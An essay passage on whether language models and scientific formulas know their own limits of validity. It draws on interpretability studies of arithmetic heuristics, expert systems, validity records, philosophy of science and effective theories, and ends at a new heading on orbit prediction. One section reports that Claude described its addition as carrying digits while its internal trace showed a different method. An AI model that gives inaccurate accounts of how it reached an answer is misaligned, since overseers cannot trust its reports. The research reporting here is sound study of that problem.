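Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models do arithmetic, concentrating on Meta's Llama3-8B. They used short problems that the model solved correctly, such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components the model relied on, they ran one problem, replaced a single component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. The components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In each of the middle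 and later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough.

The researchers then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180. Others responded to properties of the inputs, such as whether the first number was even. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of certain answers, and for 226 − 68 these contributions added up to favour 158. When the researchers disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

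A shortage of active rules did not signal where the model would fail in the paper's sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

More training did not replace the rules with a procedure, at least in Pythia-6.9B, the one model whose training history Nikankin and colleagues could follow. They examined saved versions of the model from when it first did arithmetic well onward. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version. But they point out that their models read a number such as 226 as a single token. The schoolbook method works digit by digit, so a model that reads digits separately might learn something closer to it. They also chose the categories of rule themselves, and may have missed structure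 that people don't easily recognize.

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how the model computes 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". Another finds the last digit, using a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths select 95.

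This method has its own validity domain. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the last digit corrects the estimate only if it is off by less than 5. Here the estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. If the estimate were off by 6, the sum would end in the right digit but be wrong by 10. If the rough path had an error of, say, 3% for numbers of any size, the method would become unreliable for sums above about 165.

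The last-digit component applies more broadly than the word "heuristic" suggests. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to the year before the journal's founding gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced the component with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The model therefore used a single stored fact in texts with almost nothing in common on the surface, which is the kind of sharing Hinton's argument predicts.

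### Doing and explaining

When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But their trace showed that it had used the estimate and the last-digit fact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but has to develop its own internal method of doing it.

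If the same is true of physics, it may help explain why DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes judged a formula invalid and still gave the formula's answer. A model might also switch formulas at the right place but describe the reason wrongly. To find out whether a model switches formulas at a boundary, an examiner therefore has to check its answers on both sides, because its explanation could be correct whether or not it switches.

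The explanation still has some value despite the mismatch. Carrying the 1 is a correct method for adding numbers of any length, and a model in thinking mode can write out the steps and use them. People can't report how they recall that 6 + 9 is 15 either. The important question is whether the written steps affect the answer, and the evidence on this is mixed. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, reported in Quanta Magazine, found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. The other 40% to 70% may well have mattered. Mitchell told the magazine that written reasoning improves accuracy but isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model.

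### Replies to the critics

Defenders of current systems can point out that the rules inside Llama3-8B are conditional. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is largely inactive for other results. If every rule were active only where it helped, the set would behave as if it contained knowledge of where each rule applies. Chawla and colleagues found this kind of switching in their two-game networks. Mitchell thinks people probably also use a mix of abstract models and heuristics, and some philosophers regard all of science as a patchwork of local models.

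A system that switched well between formulas would in effect be judging when one fails and replacing it, but the switching would not explain why the boundary is there. Like a stored table of errors, a switch learned for kinetic energy would not show where Newton's formula for momentum fails, because that formula reaches a given error at a different speed.

Developers also train commercial models to decline questions they can't answer, so the premise that training rewards only right answers is too simple. Anthropic found a circuit in Claude that leads it to decline by default, and features for familiar names that suppress this circuit. The model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to say which sport "Michael Batkin", an unknown person, plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

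A model can acquire an internal signal for the limits of its knowledge if training rewards it for having one. But this signal is itself a heuristic. It can misfire when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, and the model then makes something up. A similar signal for whether a formula applies would be of little use if it responded to how familiar a problem looked, since a problem about a proton near the speed of light, where Newtonian formulas fail, can look as familiar as one about a car.

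Transformers do not always learn heuristics. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithms it used. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. It had to learn only arithmetic, whereas a general language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else.

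Underspecification can help detect unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues note that disagreement among retrained copies of a model is an effective sign of them. Pairs of their ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 25% of ordinary photographs and for 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. No single copy contains this information, and the method detects the edge of the training range, which may be far from any physical boundary. For example, if every copy had learned ½mv² for kinetic energy, they would all give the same wrong answer at 0.9c.

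Methods for looking inside networks give only a partial picture. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They traced a simplified replacement for the model and checked the results by intervening in the model itself. A model that uses heuristics on one prompt may still use a more general procedure on another. Both arithmetic studies also examined models from 2024 or earlier that answered without writing out any reasoning.

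Some achievements of newer models are harder to attribute to a collection of simple rules. In May 2026 a reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that well-known negative results from Apple came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this quirk. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that reasoning models still work mostly by "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, they improve fastest in mathematics and programming because answers there can be checked and the results used for training. The two accounts differ on what should happen when an experimenter changes only the speed in a physics problem.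 A model that mostly retrieves similar solutions should tend to keep the formula that usually goes with the problem's wording, while a model that reasons about the physics should change formulas when the speed requires it.

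## The view that validity conditions must be stated explicitly

On the third view, people should write down the conditions under which each formula holds, and a program or a person should check them before relying on the answer. For kinetic energy, this would mean storing ½mv² with the condition that v is below 0.115c and the 1% error tolerance used to set that limit. A developer then wouldn't have to rely on the model to change formulas when the speed requires it. The idea goes back to the 1980s, when people wrote much of an AI system's knowledge by hand. They could have included the limits of that knowledge but often didn't.

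### Rules and mechanisms in expert systems

Expert systems are programs that apply specialist knowledge to a narrow task. A well-known one, Mycin, diagnosed diseases and recommended treatments using rules that linked symptoms to diseases. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain that people called it "shallow" because most of its chains of reasoning were short. It also had no model of how the body works, how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them. "Deep" systems reasoned from models of how things work. One of them, Sophie, calculated what a device should do. If the device behaved differently, it used the same principles to work out which part might be broken.

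Bobrow and colleagues observed that the rules in systems like Mycin often came without a statement of their limits. Keravnou and Washbrook (1989), in *What is a deep expert system?*, describe how this could harm a patient. Suppose a program for managing breast cancer is following a patient who responds well to radiotherapy and then develops lung cancer. The program needs to recognize that another system should take part, even if it can't treat lung cancer itself. Keravnou and Washbrook call this "peripheral knowledge", and they list its absence among the causes of early expert systems' limitations.

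Many researchers hoped that deep systems would do better, but these were usually too slow for real applications on the computers of the time. Chandrasekaran and Mittal (1982) offered a way around this in *Deep Versus Compiled Knowledge Approaches to Diagnostic Problem-Solving*, arguing that one can "compile" everything in a deep model that matters for diagnosis into a simpler structure, which can then solve every diagnostic problem within its scope without consulting the model. Their example was MDX, a hierarchy of specialist modules for diagnosing cholestasis, a syndrome involving the liver (Chandrasekaran, Mittal and Smith, 1981, *MDX and Related Medical Decision-Making Systems*).

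The condition "v below 0.115c" is compiled knowledge in this sense. Someone derived it from relativity, and a program can apply it without using relativity. Another quantity or tolerance requires a different number, which the program must get from the deeper theory or from a person who knows it.

Critics said that rule-based systems couldn't detect the limits of their own problem-solving, but Karp and Wilkins doubted that shallow methods were to blame. They found too little evidence to trace the problem to the use of rules, and thought it pointed only to a general lack of knowledge. They also concluded that the early systems already used most of the methods called deep. If they were right, Mycin's developers could have made it warn its users by adding rules about its limits.

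Adding the missing knowledge could take years. R1 produced complete configurations for orders of VAX computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation, but its prototype, which had about 750 rules, kept making mistakes. Staff sorted the reported problems by cause, such as incorrect or incomplete knowledge, and developers added about 2,500 more rules. Bobrow and colleagues report that somewhat under 40% of these made major refinements to what the system already covered. The finished system configured over 97% of the orders for one family of machines, but the developers often learned where a rule failed only after R1 had got an order wrong.

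### Programs that switch models

By the end of the 1980s, researchers were building programs that held several models of the same thing, with each model's assumptions written out. In *Reasoning About Assumptions in Graphs of Models*, Addanki, Cremonini and Penberthy (1989) arranged the models in a network, where each link recorded the assumptions that had to change to get from one model to another. If a prediction conflicted with an observation, the program used the error to help choose another model, since the error shows which way a value has to change.

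For example, the textbook formula for a pendulum's period assumes small swings and a weightless rod. A pendulum released from 60° takes about 7% longer per swing than the formula predicts. Dropping the small-swing assumption lengthens the predicted period, while dropping the weightless-rod assumption shortens it, so the program should drop the small-swing assumption. *Graphs of models* (1991), by the same researchers, reports three working implementations, in mechanics, thermodynamics and fluid dynamics.

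This method needs an observation to compare with the prediction. Falkenhainer and Forbus (1991), in *Compositional modeling*, wrote a program that could instead check a model's assumptions against the model's own predictions. They divided engineering knowledge into small "model fragments". Each fragment lists the objects it applies to, its simplifying assumptions, the operating conditions in which it holds and the equations that follow. For example, one can treat the flow in a pipe as smooth (laminar) if its Reynolds number is below about 2,300. The Reynolds number, a controlling ratio, is the fluid's density times its speed times the pipe's diameter, divided by the fluid's viscosity.

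In one example, two pipes connected three containers of oil, and the program had to predict how the oil levels would change. It had no information about how fast the oil would flow, so it began with the simplest assumption, laminar flow in both pipes. It solved the equations and checked the result. In one pipe, the Reynolds number never exceeded 1,100, which was consistent with the assumption. In the other, it reached 54,000, more than twenty times the limit for laminar flow. The program switched only that pipe to a turbulent model and solved the equations again. Turbulent flow loses more energy to friction, so the new model predicted smaller oscillations in that pipe.

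The program detected the error using numbers from the wrong model. This worked because the laminar equations underestimate friction in turbulent flow and so overestimate the speed and the Reynolds number, which makes a warning more likely. Newton's formula likewise overestimates the speed of a proton accelerated through 100 million volts, so a check on v/c would catch that error too.

The same check would miss the error in the Newtonian prediction for Mercury's perihelion. To catch it, someone would have had to write a different condition, based on Gm/(c²p) and the number of orbits.

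### Why written conditions did not scale

Falkenhainer and Forbus built a large model of a ship's steam plant, with 83 fragments and 89 quantities. When they asked how the furnace's mixture of fuel and air affects the flow of steam, nine modelling choices remained open, each with two options, giving 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Their program built combinations only as needed, whereas a graph of models has to store every consistent one, so each further independent choice between two options doubles the graph's size.

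Finding the conditions was a harder problem. Falkenhainer and Forbus assumed that someone already knew the limits of every approximation in their system, but acknowledged that in many cases nobody does. Many of the known limits are rules of thumb for typical tasks, commonly with a tolerance of about 5%. For instance, you can't tell from the Reynolds number limit of 2,300 which quantity becomes inaccurate above it, or by how much. A program could estimate the error afresh for each task, but this can take more computation than using the accurate model, which defeats the purpose of approximating.

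Language models might now write some of the validity conditions, because textbooks state many of them. A separate program could then enforce them. DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes judged a formula invalid and gave the formula's answer anyway. A program that blocked the formula would have prevented this, but it would not have supplied the correct formula, and it would be no more reliable than the conditions it was given.

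### Validity records

*Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) proposes a more complete way to state the conditions. Its "validity record" names the approximation, its reference model, the quantities the approximation should predict, the range of conditions and the time period. It also gives the tolerance, the scale for measuring errors and any proven upper bound on those errors. Chemists already publish something similar, called an applicability domain, with some of their prediction models.

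Their main example can be pictured as a weight on a spring in a thick liquid. Someone pulls the weight aside and lets go, and the spring draws it back against the drag of the liquid. In rescaled units, its motion follows

εx″ + x′ + x = 0, with x = 1 and x′ = 0 at the start

where x is the displacement, x′ the velocity and x″ the acceleration. The controlling ratio is ε = mk/γ², where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and γ the strength of the drag. For a light weight in a thick liquid, ε is small, so one can try dropping the first term. The solution is then x = e^(−τ), where τ is the rescaled time.

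This approximation is accurate for the displacement but not for the initial velocity. Without the first term, the weight has no inertia, so the formula gives it a velocity of −1 immediately. The real weight starts from rest and takes a short time, roughly ε, to reach that velocity. The initial velocity error is 1 for every positive value of ε, well above the tolerance of 0.05. The displacement error stays small because the weight hardly moves in so short a time.

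A corrected formula, (1 + ε)e^(−(1+ε)τ) − εe^(−τ/ε), includes this brief acceleration. The table shows how large ε can be for each formula, with a tolerance of 0.05 over times from 0 to 8.

| Formula | Quantity | Error within tolerance up to | Guaranteed up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Displacement | 0.065 | 0.026 |
| Simple | Velocity | never | never |
| Corrected | Displacement | 0.164 | 0.101 |
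| Corrected | Velocity | 0.025 | 0.016 |

These values come from Nee and colleagues, except 0.025, which follows from the corrected formula's initial velocity error of 2ε + ε².

The period of time matters as much as the quantity. If one needs the velocity only after τ = 0.1, the simple formula is accurate enough at ε = 0.03, where its largest error is about 0.047. The formula's displacement also reaches its limit well before the motion visibly changes. The weight begins to overshoot and oscillate only when ε exceeds 0.25, nearly four times that limit.

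The last column of the table is stricter because it uses a proven bound on the error instead of the true error. Nee and colleagues substitute e^(−τ) into the full equation, which leaves a remainder of εe^(−τ). From this remainder and the error in the starting velocity, they prove that the displacement error cannot exceed ε(1 + M), where M, the peak of the system's response to a brief push, lies between about 0.74 and 1. At ε = 0.05, the true error is 0.040, but the bound is 0.095, which is too large to give a guarantee.

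Such a bound, or certificate, would be most useful where the full equations take too long to solve. But calculating the remainder requires knowing those equations. Le Verrier could not have certified Newton's law of gravity for Mercury in 1859, because nobody had the equations of general relativity. A program with a graph of models could have detected that Mercury's orbit didn't fit, but it could only have switched to other models people had already written, such as one with an unseen planet.

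Some validity conditions concern how people act rather than the value of a controlling ratio. Nee and colleagues simulate data that could describe a drug that doctors give in larger doses to sicker patients. Each unit of the drug improves recovery by 2, while each unit of severity reduces it by 3. In the simulated records, recovery falls by 0.97 for each extra unit of the drug, and this relationship accounts for about 91% of the variation in recovery. It predicts well as long as doctors keep choosing doses in the same way, but if doses are assigned at random, recovery rises by 2 per unit. A validity record therefore also specifies the interventions whose effects the model should be able to predict.

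### Building dimensional consistency into a network

Nee and colleagues also tested whether a network predicts better if its developers build in a physical rule. They used the Hubbard dimer, a simple model of two electrons that move between two sites. The electrons hop with strength t, and it costs an energy U for both to occupy the same site. The task is to predict the energy gap J between two states of the pair, which is exactly

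J = [√(U² + 16t²) − U] / 2

Physicists use the approximation 4t²/U when the controlling ratio, r = |t|/U, is small. At r = 0.1, the approximation is 3.9% too high, which is acceptable if the tolerance is 5%.

The approximation predicts the size of the gap better than it predicts how the gap changes with t. The approximate gap is proportional to t², but at r = 0.1 the exact gap grows locally as t to the power 1.93. This error of 0.07 in the exponent exceeds the 0.05 that Nee and colleagues allow, so the approximation fails at that value of r. Its gaps are acceptable up to r = 0.115, but its exponent is acceptable only up to r = 0.082.

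The researchers trained two kinds of network to predict the gap. The plain network received t and U and predicted J. The ratio network received only r and predicted J/U, which the program then multiplied by U. This design guarantees dimensional consistency, so if t and U both become 100 times larger, the predicted J does too. Each network learned from 240 examples with U between 0.5 and 2 units and r between 0.02 and 0.2. The researchers repeated the training 16 times with new examples.

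The table gives the median error in the gap and the median share of test cases in which both the gap and the exponent were within tolerance.

| Test conditions | Gap error, plain | Gap error, ratio | Both acceptable, plain | Both acceptable, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same range as training | 0.139% | 0.0733% | 98.9% | 100% |
| U from 20 to 200, same r | 52.3% | 0.0768% | 0% | 100% |
| r from 0.3 to 1, same U | 9.81% | 8.71% | 0.9% | 0% |

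The built-in rule almost eliminated the error when only the energy scale changed. But r stayed within its training range in that test, so the ratio network did not have to extrapolate. The network also did not have to learn that only r matters, because the researchers had built that in.

When r itself was outside the training range, the rule hardly helped. The ratio network's typical gap error was slightly smaller than the plain network's, but its error in the exponent was slightly larger (0.149 versus 0.136). Both networks were far more accurate there than the approximation 4t²/U, whose median error was about 70%.

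Nee and colleagues also show why dimensional consistency can't determine the answer in this range. Adding a smooth bump to the exact function between r = 0.3 and r = 1 gives a function that still scales correctly, fits every training example and behaves correctly for very small and very large r. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification, and it remains even though the network has a correct physical law built in.

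The choice of r would still help with warnings. Suppose a developer adds a check that flags new cases outside the ratio network's training data. A check on U would flag cases whenever the energy scale changed, even though the predictions remain accurate. A check on r would flag cases above 0.2, which include the tests from 0.3 upwards, where the network's predictions are poor.

### Tests for language models

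The paper also presents 256 tasks for language models but reports no scores. The tasks come from 128 systems, each in two equivalent versions. For example, one version may multiply every coefficient in the oscillator's equation by the same number, which leaves ε unchanged. An examiner can check whether a model gives the same verdict for both versions. Other tasks involve interventions and choosing measurements. The paper also calculates how many measurements a researcher needs to tell two mechanisms apart.

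For the oscillator, the model has to judge separately whether the displacement error is within tolerance and whether the proven bound guarantees that it is. In 16 oscillator tasks, the error is within tolerance but the bound doesn't guarantee it. In 22 dimer tasks, the approximation is acceptable for the gap but not for the exponent. A model that has learned only that these approximations hold "when the ratio is small" would have no basis for telling such cases apart.

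The prompts supply the governing equations and name the approximation, so a high score would be evidence that a model can judge an approximation when asked. It would not show that the model checks its formulas without being asked.

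## The view that all knowledge is a patchwork of local models

The fourth view holds that scientists and engineers mostly use local models that fit together imperfectly, and that a machine that relies on many local rules differs from them less than its critics suggest. People who hold the other three views tend to hold machines to the standard of physics, where relativity shows how far Newton's formulas can be trusted, but supporters of the fourth view think science is seldom this tidy.

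### Cartwright's banknote

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued against universal laws in her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*. One of its essays, *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, starts with Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between two bodies as Gmm′/r². If the bodies are also electrically charged, the force between them is different. In a hydrogen atom, the electrical attraction between the proton and the electron is about 2 × 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational attraction, so the law of gravity alone isn't approximately right. Adding "if no other forces act" makes the law true, but it no longer covers cases where both forces matter.

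Physicists normally reply that both forces are present and add together as vectors. Cartwright answers that only the total force really exists, and that mechanics is unusual in having a general rule for combining causes. Under Fick's law, for example, a substance spreads through a mixture at a rate proportional to how steeply its concentration changes. If the temperature also varies from place to place, that variation drives a separate flow, called the Soret effect. Engineers can add a term to Fick's law for this effect, but adding a term won't work for every combination of causes.

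Cartwright (1994), in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, argues that the successes of mechanics show that it is true of the motions it can model, not that it covers every motion. She uses an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which the wind sweeps a thousand-dollar bill across a city square and a physicist has to predict where it will land. The physicist needs to know the total force on the bill, because Newton's second law gives its acceleration as that force divided by its mass. Mechanics has a simple model for the pull of gravity on the bill, but no ready-made one for the push of the wind. Many people assume that the wind is just a great many molecules exerting ordinary forces, and that a good enough model would give the right answer. Cartwright calls this an article of faith. She doesn't regard aeroplanes as a counterexample, because engineers build them to fit models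 that already work.

If she is right, Newton's second law stops holding wherever nobody can write down the forces, and no controlling ratio describes that boundary. But being unable to calculate a force shows only that the law doesn't help predict where the bill will land, not that the law is false there.

Earman, Roberts and Smith, in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, deny that physics contains real examples of laws that hold only "other things being equal". They also argue that adding this clause makes a claim untestable. Whenever a prediction fails, its defender can say that something interfered. A condition such as "v below 0.115c" doesn't have this problem, because anyone can measure v. A patchwork of laws is therefore much more useful if its users know where each law stops holding.

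Cartwright describes one case where a wider theory explains why a local one works. Pulses of light normally spread out as they travel down a glass fibre, until they blur into one another. In the right fibre, with a laser of matching power and frequency, the light changes the glass's refractive index in a way that narrows the pulse and cancels the spreading. The general theory of light and matter shows that this effect depends on the match between laser and fibre. Someone who had seen only such fibres might wrongly think that all low-loss fibres keep pulses sharp. Cartwright accepts this explanation but doesn't think that a local theory's success always needs one. An engineer who wants to change the laser does need the explanation, to predict when the pulses will start to spread again.

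### Wilson's billiard balls

Mark Wilson, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, concentrates on the places where two models meet. In *Wandering Significance* (2006), he describes classical mechanics as a façade, a set of patches that looks like a single theory from a distance, although each patch has its own rules. One of his examples is the collision of billiard balls.

The simplest local model treats the balls as perfectly rigid. It leaves out the details of the collision and uses conservation of momentum and energy to calculate the speeds afterward from the speeds before. If a ball moving at speed v hits an identical resting ball head-on, and no energy is lost, the first ball must stop and the second must move off at v.

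Now suppose the moving ball hits two resting balls that touch each other. There are three unknown final speeds but still only two equations. The last ball could leave at v while the other two end up at rest, or the first could bounce back at v/3 while the other two move forward at 2v/3. The second outcome also conserves both quantities, since −⅓ + ⅔ + ⅔ = 1 for momentum and 1/9 + 4/9 + 4/9 = 1 for energy.

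To find out what happens, a physicist has to switch to a model in which the balls squash slightly and spring back. This contradicts the first model, in which the balls are rigid. The elastic model also fails when a blow is hard enough to dent or crack a ball. Predicting that damage requires a model of the material's internal structure.

On this account, much of an expert's knowledge of mechanics consists of knowing when to switch from one local model to another. In the three-ball problem, the need to switch is clear because the rigid-ball equations no longer have a unique solution. Many approximations give no such sign when they fail. For example, ½mv² still gives a single value for the kinetic energy of an object moving at 0.9c, but that value is 69% too low.

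### Effective theories

Physicists work with local theories systematically by using effective theories, which describe what happens at one scale of distance or energy without describing what happens at much smaller distances or higher energies. A standard example is Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Fermi treated the decay as happening at a single point, with a strength set by one measured constant.

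Physicists now know that another particle, the W boson, carries the interaction. Its contribution is proportional to

1/(M² − q²) = (1/M²) × [1 + (q/M)² + …]

where M is the mass of the W boson and q measures the energy and momentum that it carries, both in units of energy. M is 80.4 GeV (billion electronvolts), about 86 times the mass of a proton. In neutron decay, q is at most 0.0013 GeV, so the second term in the brackets is less than three parts in ten billion. Fermi could ignore it without knowing that the W boson existed, because at low energies almost everything about the boson that matters is contained in the constant he took from experiment. This is what physicists mean by a separation of scales: q is so much smaller than M that the details at M hardly affect the result.

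The first neglected term also shows where the theory becomes inaccurate. It reaches 1% at a q of about 8 GeV and 10% at about 25 GeV. Calculating these figures requires knowing M, but physicists could make a rougher estimate from Fermi's theory alone. The measured constant is about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV squared, and one over its square root is an energy, 293 GeV. At energies of a few hundred GeV, the theory starts to predict probabilities greater than 1, so it had to fail by then. This estimate was nearly four times too high, but it gave physicists an upper limit on the theory's domain long before experimenters at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, confirmed its replacement by finding the W boson in 1983.

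The same approach applies to kinetic energy. A physicist who knew nothing of relativity could add an unknown correction to Newton's formula, writing ½mv²[1 + (v/s)²], where s is a speed to be found from experiment. An accurate measurement at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) would give an energy about 0.75% above Newton's value, which makes s about 1.15c. So this small discrepancy would show roughly where Newton's formula fails altogether.

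Effective theories support the patchwork view because every effective theory is local, including those physicists call fundamental. In 1994 the physicist John Donoghue showed how to treat general relativity as an effective theory. At the surface of the Sun, the leading quantum correction to gravity is less than one part in 10⁸⁷. But this result also counts against using the patchwork view to defend AI systems that rely on heuristics, because physicists can estimate where general relativity fails without having its replacement, while the heuristics inside Llama3-8B came with no estimate of their errors.

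The method needs a gap between scales. In turbulent air, large eddies break up into smaller ones all the way down to about a millimetre, so there is no obvious scale at which to stop. Cartwright's banknote is a problem of this kind. The method can also miss something its users have left out entirely. If an unseen planet had been pulling on Mercury, no expansion in v/c would have revealed it.

### Understanding by degrees

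If human knowledge is also local, it may be more useful to ask how much a system understands than whether it understands at all. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, published in April, offers a definition that could apply to people, machines or organizations. A system understands a property of something to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains an internal model that is adequate for some aspect of the thing.
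- The model tracks the property without memorizing it.
- Stable rules connect the model's terms to the thing itself.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Understanding increases as a model explains more with fewer terms and as its predictions stay accurate under a wider range of changes that shouldn't matter. For example, Kepler understood planetary orbits better than Tycho Brahe, whose observations he used, and Newton understood them better than Kepler.

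Freeborn argues that neural networks often meet these conditions. In his clearest example, he trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. He trained it on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of the training pairs right but failed on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. By then, its scores for the possible answers varied in a simple repeating pattern, as one would expect if they depended only on the sum. He penalized large weights during training, and earlier work found that networks trained without this penalty continue to memorize.

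In another example, Freeborn compared two systems trained on Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky. The other had elliptical orbits built in and only had to find their dimensions. The second system put the eccentricity of Mars's orbit at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093, while the curve-fitting system gave no value for it. Freeborn acknowledges that the built-in assumptions may explain much of the second system's success.

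Freeborn calls the usual result "fractured understanding". A network's internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the problem, and it may use many local rules instead of a few general ones. A small change in the input can move it from one rule to another and abruptly change its behaviour. Some of the rules are shortcuts, and the network may mix separate factors so that it can't reuse them. He thinks this is common because flexible networks can fit data with a patchwork, training tends to find a patchwork first, and there is little pressure to replace it once the errors are small.

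He would count it as evidence of understanding if a network still predicted correctly after changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as different lighting in a photograph. He looks to interventions like those in the Othello experiments for evidence that a network uses the information inside it.

None of Freeborn's four conditions requires a system to know where its model stops being adequate. A network that had learned only ½mv² could meet all four for slow bodies. Freeborn notes that a physicist who can catch a ball on Earth would probably miss it on the Moon. What he calls understanding can therefore be shallow knowledge. A test for deep knowledge also has to include changes that do matter, such as a change in speed.

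Patchworks also differ in how much their parts support each other. Freeborn borrows the term "monstrous" from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis for a theory whose parts give each other no support. Newtonian mechanics and relativity are connected, because relativity reduces to Newton's formulas at low speeds. A large error in those formulas for cars would therefore also be evidence against relativity. If a network stores separate rules for cars and protons, success with one need not be evidence for the other.

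### Understanding in particle physics

In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt set a stricter standard, under which scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with an intelligible theory. They call a theory intelligible if scientists can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For instance, anyone who knows that kinetic energy is ½mv² can see that doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

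A network may pick up a concept from such a theory without giving scientists this ability. Boge and de Regt describe a 2018 experiment by Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, who trained a network to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a new particle from ordinary ones. Physicists usually do this with the invariant mass, which they calculate from the energies and momenta of the particles that reach the detector. The network received only the more basic measurements. When the experimenters reweighted the data so that the invariant mass no longer distinguished the two groups, the network could no longer tell them apart, so it had evidently been using the invariant mass. But someone who had never heard of invariant mass might not have recognised what the network was using.

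A second case shows how easily a network's errors can be mistaken for knowledge of where its model fails. Researchers trained networks to compress and reconstruct images of the particle sprays, or jets, produced in ordinary collisions. The networks reconstructed jets from top quarks badly, which seemed to show that they could detect unfamiliar physics. In 2021, Finke and colleagues instead trained a network on top-quark jets and tested whether it would flag ordinary ones. It did worse than random guessing, probably because top-quark jets are more complex and the network's error measured an image's complexity rather than its unfamiliarity.

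Boge and de Regt also treat understanding as a matter of degree. They adopt a proposal to test it with questions about what happens, why it happens, and what would happen if something changed. The what-if questions are the most relevant to approximations, if some of the changes go beyond the range where an approximation holds.

### How novices and experts sort problems

People don't always recognize which principle applies either. In the 1981 study *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to group 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates mostly grouped the problems by their wording and by the objects in them, such as springs or ramps. The PhD students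 grouped them by principle, such as the conservation of energy.

The researchers then wrote problems in which appearance and principle conflicted. In one pair, a man lowers himself on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. One problem asks for the tension in the rope, which calls for Newton's second law. The other asks how fast the man hits the ground, which is easiest to find from conservation of energy. The pattern was the same, though only a few people took part in this follow-up. In another task, experts describing a type of problem mentioned the conditions for using a principle, while novices mostly listed features such as the angle of the slope.

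A language model that chooses a formula from a problem's vocabulary resembles these novices. The study supports the claim that critics sometimes hold machines to a standard that many people don't meet. But it shows that people can learn to look past the wording. It doesn't show that they recognize the limits of a theory, because Newtonian mechanics was valid for all the problems and the participants only had to choose among its principles.

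### Records of failure

The patchwork view is harder to defend when one compares machines with communities instead of individuals. An engineer may not know why a formula fails, but the profession can record the failure and warn later engineers. On 7 November 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, then four months old, twisted apart in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but not for how a moving deck and the air around it can amplify each other's motion. After investigators studied the collapse, wind-tunnel tests became routine for long suspension bridges.

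The same history shows that recording a failure doesn't ensure that later designers will heed it. In 1854, wind destroyed a suspension bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling, and a newspaper described the deck twisting before it fell. By the 1930s, designers were building lighter and more slender bridges without treating such accidents as a warning.

Freeborn's definition suggests that, if an organization can count as the system that understands, it is fairer to compare the engineering profession with the combination of a network, its developers and their records. A written validity check would count as part of the machine's own ability if the developers set it in advance and it ran automatically. Without such a check, a user who notices a network using ½mv² at half the speed of light usually corrects only that one answer. The network's weights stay the same until its developers learn of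 the error and retrain it.

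## Do networks that predict orbits learn the law of gravity?

Planetary orbits are a good test case for the four views. If the only force on a planet is the pull of its star, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravity give the same path, so a network trained only to predict positions could have learned either one.

### Ten million simulated solar systems

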